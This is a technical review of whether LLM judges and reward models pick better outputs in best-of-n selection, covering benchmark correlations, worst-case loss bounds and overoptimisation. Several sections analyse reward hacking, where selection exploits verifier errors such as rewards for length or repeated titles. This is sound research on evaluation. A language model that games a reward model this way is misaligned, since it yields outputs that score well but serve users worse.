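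The evidence largely supports the reply. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five LLM judges compared answers from nine systems in about 4,000 contests that people had also voted on. The judges' median agreement with the votes was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were much better at ranking the nine systems, and the median judge ordered only 6 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people. One judge differed on 15 of the 36, close to the 18 expected by chance, so averaging doesn't make every judge's ranking reliable. Landesberg and Narayan found that averaging a judge's raw scores put 91% of pairs of models in the same order as GPT-5's labels, but one of their five models was deliberately bad and easy to rank last.

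Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge favours long answers and model A writes longer ones, adding prompts will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Prompt averages also cancel out when two whole models answer the same prompts, because the difference between the models' average scores is the average of their differences on each prompt. The overall correlation therefore isn't quite the right measure even for comparing whole models. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) instead correlates differences in automatic scores with differences in human ratings. It shows that the square of this correlation is roughly the share of human ratings that a developer can save by combining a few ratings with many automatic scores, so a correlation of 0.5 would save about a quarter. Prompt averages do matter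 when the two models answer different prompts, for example when a company compares this month's users with last month's.

A judge that ranks models well may still select outputs poorly. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked judges by how well they ordered whole systems and, separately, by how well they handled single comparisons. The two rankings differed substantially.

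### What should a validation report include?

Landesberg recommends reporting at least the overall correlation, the within-prompt correlation, recovery and top-choice accuracy. Those numbers are hard to interpret without a description of the candidates. In Landesberg's main test, adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each pool raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the ordinary answers.

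A report on a verifier for best-of-n should therefore say who or what supplied the labels, which generator wrote the candidates and how many there were per prompt. For those pools, it should give:

- the within-prompt correlation, with the overall correlation beside it for comparison
- the share of pairs with tied scores, and the share of prompts with a tie for the top score
- pairwise accuracy with ties counted as half
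- how often the verifier picks the best candidate, next to the 1/n expected from a random choice
- recovery, together with the gain that perfect selection would bring, since recovering 80% of a negligible gain isn't worth paying for extra candidates

Each figure needs a confidence interval that treats the prompt as the unit, because candidates for the same prompt are not independent. Judging by Landesberg's main test, 500 prompts would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on recovery. That is enough prompts to distinguish a recovery of 20% from one of 50%, but often too few to choose between two similar verifiers.

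## Do reward models with higher benchmark scores select better outputs?

The human studies described so far tested one verifier or a handful, but a developer usually has dozens of public reward models to choose from. The obvious choice is the one with the highest benchmark score. This works only if the models rank in the same order on the developer's own outputs. If every model loses 20 points of accuracy there, the top scorer is still the best choice.

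### Does one benchmark score predict another?

Reward models rank very differently on general benchmarks and on writing benchmarks. Skywork-Reward, a general-purpose reward model, scores 93% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, but 60.5% on Chakrabarty and colleagues' Writing Quality Benchmark. Their Writing Quality Reward Model scores 74.3% there, but only 24.0% on StoryRMB, Xia and colleagues' benchmark of four-story sets, where guessing would score 25%. Choosing among four stories instead of two explains only part of that drop, because 74% accuracy on pairs would still give about 41% on sets of four if the errors were unrelated.

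General benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. On RewardBench 2, the 27-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward scores 75.8 and the 8-billion-parameter version scores 73.1. The order reverses on the benchmark from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), where the larger model gets 65% of the helpfulness pairs right and the smaller one 78%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. On its pairs of right and wrong answers, the larger model scores 56% and the smaller one 61%. An LLM judge's score can also depend on its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% on those pairs with one standard prompt and 59% with another.

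Published correlations between benchmarks look much stronger than these examples suggest. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench 2 and four other tests, and every pair of the five tests had a correlation of at least 0.89. But they had deliberately trained three of the 17 on data with flipped preference labels. One of the three scores 21.9% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, so any benchmark can distinguish it from a sound model.

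The agreement is much weaker among the 14 sound models. One of the five tests, the human part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, measures agreement with 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users. Its correlation with RewardBench is 0.94 over all 17 models but only 0.26 over the 14, and its correlation with RewardBench 2 drops from 0.89 to 0.46. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 still correlate at 0.90 over the 14, so they apparently have much in common that is unrelated to how Chatbot Arena users vote.

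Tuning to a benchmark may be one cause. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed more closely for their own reward models than for other developers', and they suspect some developers optimised for the first version. They also found that reward models slightly favour text by the language model they were built from, so a reward model's benchmark score can depend on which language models wrote the answers.

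### How well did RewardBench 2 predict best-of-16?

The most encouraging result comes from the largest study of selection. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, which covered mathematics, programming, factual questions, reasoning, following instructions and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average score of the answers it picked was 0.87.

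Six of the seven tests scored these picks with answer keys or automatic checks, and the seventh, AlpacaEval 2, used a language model as the judge. Humans judged none of them. The result is good evidence about questions with right answers but little evidence about stories or advice.

The choice of generator also helped. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, but too many of the 16 answers were already correct for the reward models' selections to matter much. Results on the different tests then stopped correlating even with one another, so they used the weaker Tulu model. A developer with a strong generator faces the same problem.

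The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of scores, whereas a developer chooses among the better ones. If the relation is linear and equally noisy at every score, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 among models with half the spread of scores, and to 0.40 among models with a quarter of the spread.

The 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues describe individually show how this can happen. The last column gives the average scores of generators they trained by reinforcement learning against each reward model. The average before this training was 54.1. The two result columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.

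| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu's preference data | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two built on a Tulu model, with Skywork's preference data only | 65.8 and 67.1 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
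| Three deliberately spoiled | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The correlation between the first two columns of numbers is 0.91 over all 17 models and 0.65 without the spoiled ones. The clearest exceptions are the two models trained only on Skywork's data, which scored higher on RewardBench 2 than seven of the nine models in the row above but selected worse outputs than eight of them. One spoiled model, with a score of 41.4, selected about as well as these two. Skywork's developers assembled the data from existing datasets to produce reward models that score highly on existing benchmarks, and in this experiment the data raised scores more than it improved selection.

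### Which benchmark predicted selection best?

Malik and colleagues report scores on all five benchmarks for the same models, so the benchmarks can be compared as predictors. The table excludes the three spoiled models. Its last column gives the best-of-16 result for the model that scored highest on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 result | Result of its top-scoring model |
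|---|---|---|
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.88 | 53.6 or 54.7 (two models tie) |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, right and wrong answers | 0.85 | 56.4 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | 55.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | 56.4 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 54.7 |

Agreement with ordinary users' votes had the highest correlation, although most of the selection tests were graded with answer keys. The second row has an unfair advantage because two of its five sources, a mathematics test and an instruction-following test, are also among the selection tests.

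Fourteen models are too few to establish this order. The 95% confidence interval for RewardBench 2's correlation runs from about 0.18 to 0.88, and many of the models share training data or a base model, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, the last column shows that a developer who followed any of the five benchmarks would have done better than one who picked a reward model at random. The average of the 14 results is 52.4, and the best is 56.4.

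The two columns also support different conclusions. RewardBench 2 ranks the best model first despite having the second-lowest correlation. The human votes have the highest correlation, but the model they rank first is not as good. This can happen because correlation measures agreement across the whole ranking, while the developer only needs the top of the ranking to be right.

### What happens when the true preference is known?

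Human labels are expensive and noisy, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model to define the true preference. They trained ten reward models from the same version of Llama 3 and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true preference and tested the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations.

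For each combination, they measured how accurately the tested model reproduced the true model's preferences on RewardBench pairs. They then ran best-of-n selection and calculated the tested model's recovery. The rank correlation between accuracy and recovery was 0.75, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues call the relation between accuracy and results weak, which understates that figure. They are right that reward models of similar accuracy could still differ considerably in recovery. The most accurate reward model was often not the best selector. The reciprocal of its rank among the selectors averaged 0.63. This average would be 1 if the model always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

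They also varied how they measured accuracy and found that the subject of the test pairs mattered. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with recovery on mathematics prompts, compared with at most 0.34 for any other category. Malik and colleagues likewise found that the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 was especially informative about selection in mathematics and programming. A developer who looks only at the overall benchmark average can therefore miss the part that matters for their product.

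Testing on the generator's own answers did not raise the rank correlation. It was 0.64 with pairs written by the generator that Wen and colleagues used for selection, between 0.68 and 0.70 with pairs by three other models, and 0.75 with RewardBench's original pairs. This seems to conflict with LitBench, whose reward model was less accurate on machine-written stories. But the ten models here had the same base model and training prompts, and differed only in how many labels were wrong. All of them had been exposed to text by language models, and none had been trained on the preferences of a particular forum, so unfamiliar text was unlikely to change their order. The experiment also measures only that order, which can stay the same even if a change of text lowers every model's accuracy.

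Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66. For a fixed total number of answers, Wen and colleagues found that having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, rather than an excellent answer with a middling one.

### Do benchmarks with model-made labels predict selection?

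Zhou and colleagues built RMB from real users' prompts in 49 scenarios, with answers by 14 language models. GPT-4 scored the answers, and its scores determined the labels. On a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with those labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Human labellers of Reddit summaries agreed with each other at a similar rate, so GPT-4 may have been about as reliable as another human annotator.

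RMB also contains a selection test, in which the reward model must score one good answer above every answer in a list of worse ones. Zhou and colleagues report that both this test and RMB's pairs correlate positively with best-of-n results on four outside test sets, and more strongly than RewardBench does. They found that the selection test predicts those results better than the pairs do. The correlations appear to be moderate, because their chart's scale ends at 0.6. The study scored the selected answers automatically, so it doesn't show whether people preferred them.

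*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, using questions whose askers had each explained what they wanted from an answer. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that avoided meeting them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so the main difference was whether the answer suited the asker.

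Ma, Gao and colleagues had a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, write 16 answers to each question. Six reward models each picked one answer per question, and another language model, told what each person wanted, graded the picks. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26.

Six reward models are too few for that number to mean much, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual significance threshold. One model also accounts for most of the disagreement between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by picks. InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters was the least accurate of the six, at 54% on average, but its picks ranked second. Among the other five, the rank correlation is 0.70.

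The anomaly may arise because both answers in a benchmark pair were competent and differed only in personal fit. The pool came from a tiny generator, whose answers presumably also differ in whether they are coherent or address the question at all. A reward model that cannot judge personal fit could still help by avoiding the worst answers. An ungraded draft scored about 0.14 on the judge's scale, and selecting with InternLM2's smallest model raised that to 0.22, nearly as much as the best of the six did.

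Ma, Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the relation as strong and the benchmark as a faithful predictor. They cite a second measure, on which the benchmark scored 0.92 out of 1, but that measure gives most of its weight to the top of the list. Because the benchmark ranked the best selector first, it would have scored at least 0.90 even if it had ranked the other five in exactly the wrong order. They also cite narrow confidence intervals, but those are for each model's accuracy over hundreds of questions, not for the relation across six models.

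The language model judge is a better substitute for human judgement here than in most such studies. It preferred the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs. But those pairs were built to differ clearly in how well they suited the user, and answers from one small generator are harder to tell apart.

### What can a correlation of 0.87 guarantee?

People usually cite correlations like these as a reason to trust a benchmark's choice. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) computes the largest loss that any evaluator with a given correlation could cause, where the loss is the true performance of the best option minus that of the chosen one. The title refers to tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct, when forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

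This loss can be very large even when the benchmark correlates strongly with true performance. Suppose there are 113 reward models, with true performance measured on a scale from 0 to 1. One scores 1, 54 score 0.5 and 58 score 0. A benchmark scores 111 of them correctly, but gives the best model 0.5 and one of the worst slightly more than 0.5. The developer picks that bad model because it ranks first, and so gets a true performance of 0 when 1 was available, which is the largest possible loss. The correlation between benchmark and true performance is still 0.97.

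The correlation stays high because it depends on squared errors summed over all 113 models, and only two models contribute any error. But the developer's choice depends on those two models. With more models, the same two errors would lower the correlation less, so ruling them out would take a higher correlation.

Viola turns this into a general rule. The setting is a table with K options and any number of tasks, and the evaluator's favourite is chosen on each task. A correlation r can exclude the largest possible loss only if

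1 − r² < 2.92/K

For 113 options the right-hand side is 0.026, so r would have to exceed about 0.987. RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 is well below that, so it provides no worst-case guarantee. Neither does Preference Proxy Evaluations' correlation of 0.80 over nine reward models, because nine options require about 0.84.

Viola stresses that the bound shows what is possible, not what is likely, and that it covers evaluators no one would build. If benchmark scores and true performance were jointly normal across the 113 reward models, the best-of-n calculation would also apply to choosing a reward model. Choosing the one with the highest benchmark score would then be expected to achieve 87% of the possible gain over choosing one at random.

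A developer should expect a result between the two cases, probably closer to the normal one. Benchmark errors are not purely random, because tuning a reward model to a benchmark raises its score without necessarily improving its selections. Models tuned this way tend to rank near the top, where errors do the most damage. The easiest protection is to compare the outputs that the five or ten highest-scoring models select on the product's own prompts.

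### Which measure tracked the actual losses?

Viola also measured real losses, this time with candidate answers as the options and reward models as the evaluators. The data come from Frick and colleagues, who collected 32 answers to each question from five tests with answer keys, covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. After exclusions, each test had about 500 questions, each with at least one right and one wrong answer. Fourteen scorers, including a simple baseline based on length, each picked an answer to every question.

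Every question had a right answer available, so the loss is the share of questions on which the scorer picked a wrong one. Viola compared the ranking of the 14 scorers by loss with their rankings by several offline measures, using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Offline measure | Agreement with actual loss, median of five tests |
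|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy among answers to the same question | 0.86 |
| Average correlation within questions | 0.82 |
| Correlation over all answers pooled | 0.64 |

A coefficient of 0.86 means that pairwise accuracy put about 93% of pairs of scorers in the right order, compared with about 82% for the pooled correlation. This fits the earlier argument that differences between prompts distort a pooled correlation but do not affect selection. Viola had not planned to test the within-question correlation, so its result is more tentative.

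In the worst case, a verifier can have high pairwise accuracy and still select poorly, just as it can with a high correlation. Suppose one of the 32 answers is right and the verifier always ranks it second. It orders 30 of the 31 pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, so its accuracy is 97%, yet it picks a wrong answer every time. The actual reward models' mistakes were spread widely enough that the models with fewer misranked pairs also tended to make better picks.

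This strongly supports measuring pairwise accuracy within prompts if a developer can label answers from the intended generator. It is weaker support for trusting a public benchmark, because Viola computed the accuracy and the loss from the same answers. The audit shows which summary of a test best describes selection on that test, but not whether accuracy on one set of answers predicts selection from another, which is where the reward models for writing had trouble.

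A high rank among the 14 scorers also did not guarantee useful selection. Viola compared each scorer with a rule that always returns the answer in the same position, such as the seventeenth, using whichever position turned out best. Position carries no information, so this rule is random choice plus some luck, which adds perhaps four percentage points with 500 questions. It still beat the scorer in 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and test.

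### Why is reinforcement learning harder to predict?

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of selection better than those of reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, its rank correlation with results was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

Of the 17 reward models in the table above, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and made the best selections. But when used to train a Tulu generator, they raised its average score from 54.1 to at most 56.4, while nine lower-scoring reward models built on Tulu raised it to about 60. Malik and colleagues conclude that for reinforcement learning, a reward model should come from the same family as the generator. They also found a smaller drop in performance when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning.

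Among the nine well-matched models, scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the generators trained with them all ended up within 1.2 points of each other. Above a modest level, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better generator. Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance gives one reason why accuracy alone can't predict how well training will work. These findings give developers who only want to select outputs no reason to avoid a high-scoring reward model from another family.

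Frick and colleagues used different reward models to train copies of one language model, then had Chatbot Arena users vote on the resulting models. Viola reports that, across nine reward models, scores on Frick and colleagues' benchmark had a correlation of 0.80 with the trained models' results in the voting. Among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those results.

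The users in that experiment compared answers from trained models, not answers that a reward model had picked from several candidates, so the 0.80 also reflects everything that happened during training. It does suggest that an offline score can indirectly predict ordinary people's preferences, and that the choice of benchmark can determine whether the prediction is in the right direction.

### Has anyone compared many reward models with human judges?

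None of the studies reported here relates the offline accuracy of many reward models to human judgements of the outputs they select. Malik and colleagues tested many reward models but scored the selected outputs mostly against answer keys. In the study by Frick and colleagues, people voted on trained models rather than on selected outputs. The studies in which people judged selected outputs covered too few verifiers to estimate a correlation.

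The closest substitute comes from machine translation. Viola repeated the audit on 32 sets of human-graded translations. Each set covered 10 to 20 translation systems and was scored by 13 to 32 automatic metrics. Viola used each metric to select the highest-scoring system in each subject area, such as news or speech. Pairwise accuracy within subject areas had a median agreement of 0.56 with the actual loss, compared with 0.32 for the pooled correlation. Pairwise accuracy was again the better guide, but it was much less reliable with human grades than with answer keys. Noise in the human grades may explain part of the difference.

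In 587 of 702 cases, following the metric also gave worse translations than using the single best system for every subject area would have. The metrics were used to choose between whole systems, with quality averaged over many sentences. A verifier that selects single outputs does not benefit from such averaging.

Xia and colleagues have already collected human rankings of stories, which supply much of the data needed to answer this question for stories. Anyone with access to the rankings could run several dozen public reward models on the same stories and compare the average human rank of each model's picks with its scores on LitBench, StoryRMB and RewardBench 2. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation would require about 14 reward models if the correlation is 0.7, and about 29 if it is 0.5. The models would need to differ in training data and base model, because 29 similar models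 would provide much less independent evidence.

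## Does choosing from more candidates keep improving the result?

Under the normal model, choosing from more candidates always gives a better output, though each extra candidate helps less. With real reward models, adding candidates can stop improving true quality or start to lower it, a problem called overoptimisation.

### Why errors matter more in a larger pool

The top-scoring output is usually better than average, but its score usually overstates its quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. With a 78% accurate verifier under the normal model, error makes up 1 − ρ², or about 41%, of the winning score's lead over the pool average. That share is the same for every n, so the winner's quality and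 the amount by which its score overstates it both keep rising as the pool grows. Quality can fall only if errors are worse among the highest scores than among lower ones.

Offline accuracy can easily miss such errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that, 97% of the time, their larger reward model preferred a correct summary to one with the people's roles swapped. But given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it preferred the repetition 42% of the time. A generator rarely repeats a title, so this fault hardly affects offline accuracy, but it is more likely to matter in a large pool of candidates.

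*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which part of the score range matters at each n. Let u be an output's rank by score among everything the generator might write for the prompt, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Best-of-n returns that output n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the generator alone would. At n = 64, half of all selected outputs come from the top 1.1% of scores, so how the verifier scores the other 99% has limited influence on the result.

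### How far does selection move the outputs?

The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each selected output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average over selected outputs. Here that is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹). Since log u averages −1/n among selected outputs, the result is

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. The table gives its value for three pool sizes.

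| n | Divergence | Half of selected outputs come from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 16% of scores |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.1% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.07% |

The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and never tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this bound with exact values for generators that have a limited set of outputs. If a generator has only ten equally likely answers, selection can make the best one at most ten times as likely, so the divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.30. The formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. For stories, which almost never repeat word for word, the formula is very nearly exact.

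### Selecting from 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test of selecting from large pools and had people judge the results. A 1.3-billion-parameter model generated up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post. The researchers then selected one using either a reward model or ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They tried three reward models, including an earlier version trained on about three quarters as much data.

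When ROUGE was used to select summaries, quality peaked at a smaller n than with any of the reward models and then fell much faster. Even at the peak, labellers liked the summaries much less than those selected by the reward models. ROUGE was also less accurate offline, even though it could compare each candidate with a human-written summary. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the original generators and about 50% of pairs from generators trained on human feedback. The reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of the latter pairs.

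The same team used an earlier reward model to train generators by reinforcement learning. As training continued, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The most heavily trained generator diverged from the original by about 250. Best-of-n would need a number of candidates more than a hundred digits long to diverge that far, so the worst failures from reinforcement learning are weak evidence about selection. Divergence is also an imperfect measure for comparing the two methods, because training can change a generator in ways that affect neither score nor quality. When the average score was the same, labellers found summaries from the two methods about equally good.

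### A curve for the rise and fall

Measuring such a curve precisely takes a great many human votes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and selected outputs with the smaller models. The gold model then scored the selected outputs. With d as the square root of the divergence, its scores followed

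gain = d × (α − β × d)

The constant α sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed that it predicted results for pools of up to 60,000.

The formula implies that the gain changes little over a wide range of pool sizes around the best one. If the best size is 1,024, a pool of 4 would give 55% of the maximum gain, a pool of 64 would give 93%, and a pool of 60,000 would still give 91%. If real reward models follow this curve, a developer who picks too large a pool mostly wastes computing time and loses little quality.

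Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. β was smaller for larger reward models. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's offline performance predicts how well it selects from many candidates. With 1,000 candidates, reward models with similar loss on held-out comparisons tended to select about equally well, whether they had reached that loss through larger size or more data. They call this weak evidence. The conditions also favoured such a result, because every reward model had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model.

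Human ratings might decline earlier or more steeply than the gold model's scores did. The gold model and the smaller models both came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share faults, as can happen in other tests where one model scores another's selections. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their experiment can't measure any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### How much does more training data help?

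Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labelled pairs. They used these models to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain across all values of n grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons.

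Their explanation is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, only some of which are relevant to a given prompt. At most, the comparisons can reveal which of those relevant outputs is best, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. In this theory, a larger pool stops helping once its divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Since the divergence is close to log n − 1 for a pool of n candidates, the largest useful pool should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of training data.

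The gain grows extremely slowly. On the fitted curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to 1.2 billion would add only as much as going from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on log M fitted about as well, and on that curve the same increase would require going from 300,000 to 150 million. The square-root pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, but they have not yet tested it with human preferences.

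### When must selection fail?

If the score equals quality plus an independent error, the result of choosing from a very large pool depends on how rare extreme errors are. Suppose half of a generator's answers are right, and each answer's score is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, plus a random error.

If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scores 3 is right with odds of 12 to 1, and one that scores 4 is right with odds of 33 to 1. Higher scores are stronger evidence that an answer is right, so the success rate climbs towards 100% with more candidates. If errors instead become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of size, as in a Laplace distribution, the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 for every score above 1, and the success rate levels off at 73%. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of Student's t distribution, extreme errors are common enough that a huge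 score is almost no evidence that the answer is right. The success rate rises at first and then falls back towards 50%.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result and confirm it in simulations. They also show that selection can do worse than a random choice when errors are larger for bad outputs, even if the errors are normally distributed. In one such simulation, quality declined as n grew, even though the verifier ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

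Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem is named "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement. It is also stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad, because some of these measures turn more than once. Suppose answers are right if their scores fall between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.05%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a right answer 45% of the time at n = 1, 75% at n = 4, 7% at n = 64 and 99% at n = 10,000, so the success rate turns twice.

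The version by Gui and colleagues avoids this problem. They prove that the best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than the curve of average quality against score rank. If the score-rank curve has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first n where best-of-n quality falls. But if quality is still rising at the largest n tested, it may yet fall with larger pools, because the reward model may be faulty in a part of the score range that the test hardly reached.

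### Is best-of-n the best way to select?

Researchers also disagree about whether best-of-n is optimal. Huang, Block and colleagues argued in 2025 that a method that limits how far selection moves from the generator's usual outputs does better. But Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n is optimal if the developer chooses n well.

Huang and colleagues study average true reward, while Sriraman and Block study how often the selected output beats an ordinary one. If selection slightly improves 95 answers in 100 and makes the other five disastrous, its win rate is excellent but its average reward may be poor. The papers also measure the verifier's errors differently. Huang and colleagues use the size of its scoring mistakes, and Sriraman and Block use the share of pairs it misranks. Sriraman and Block argue that when people supply only comparisons, a numerical true reward may not be meaningful.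 That is a good reason to prefer win rates for stories. For medical advice, where a few terrible answers matter more than many small improvements, the average seems the better goal.

Both sides agree that choosing from too many candidates can make the result worse. With 99% accuracy, the minimum win rate guaranteed by Sriraman and Block's earlier formula peaks at 81% when n = 9 and falls to 34% when n = 64, although the actual win rate may be much higher.

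### A rise and fall in mathematics, and a penalty for unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block had a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answer reasoning questions up to 512 times each. A reward model chose an answer, and an answer key decided whether it was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell by almost 8 points. They believe that large pools contain odd answers that the reward model can't judge properly, and their remedy, called caution, is to penalise those answers. It works as follows:

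1. Take the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes from a prompt and an answer.
2. Generate ordinary answers to a set of training prompts, and train a small network to predict the features of those answers. This requires no human labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure how far the network's prediction is from the actual features. The error should be small for a familiar kind of answer and large for an unusual one.
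4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, and select the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 with a prediction error of 1.5, and answer B scores 1.4 with an error of 0.2. Ordinary best-of-n picks A. Subtracting 0.8 times the error from 0.2 times the score gives 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 for A and 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12 for B, so this method picks B. Weights near these worked best on GSM8K. Larger networks predicted the features more accurately than the small one but were worse at flagging unusual answers, because they could predict the features of those answers too.

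The table gives accuracy at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced the decline, even on the two tests whose prompts were not used to train the small network. On those two tests, however, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The reward model was therefore making the results worse, and the penalty helped partly by counteracting it.

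Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set format, and the penalty favoured answers that followed it. Selecting those answers could raise measured accuracy without selecting better reasoning. For stories, penalising unusual text might remove the most original candidates along with the broken ones.

### How can a developer spot failure at a given n?

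Gui and colleagues propose a test called tail calibration, which needs a pool of answers whose true quality is known. For each prompt, the developer ranks the answers by score and subtracts the average quality of the whole pool from the average quality of the top-ranked answers. If the difference is negative, the answers that the reward model scores highest are worse than average. The developer then chooses a limit on n using half of the prompts and checks whether it helps on the other half.

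They applied the test to the answers Frick and colleagues had collected, 32 per question, and used the top four. Of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five subjects, six had a negative difference, all in programming. For three of these six, a random answer was better than any selection. One, InternLM2-7B, lost 17 percentage points by n = 32. Only one of the 65 combinations, Eurus-RM-7B on programming, showed a statistically clear rise and fall. It peaked at n = 2 and had lost 6 points by n = 32.

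Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on mathematics with pools of up to 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a clear decline. The steep fall in *From Curiosity to Caution* therefore doesn't occur in every setup. That paper used a smaller generator, different reward models and pools twice as large.

Tail calibration predicted where a limit on n would help with an AUC of 0.98. Pairwise accuracy on the same pools reached 0.97, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both estimates are uncertain because a limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 half-samples. Accuracy can in theory miss faults among the top scores, but most of the reward models that failed here also ranked ordinary pairs badly. Unlike pairwise accuracy, tail calibration also shows roughly at which n problems start.

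### Limiting n or softening the choice

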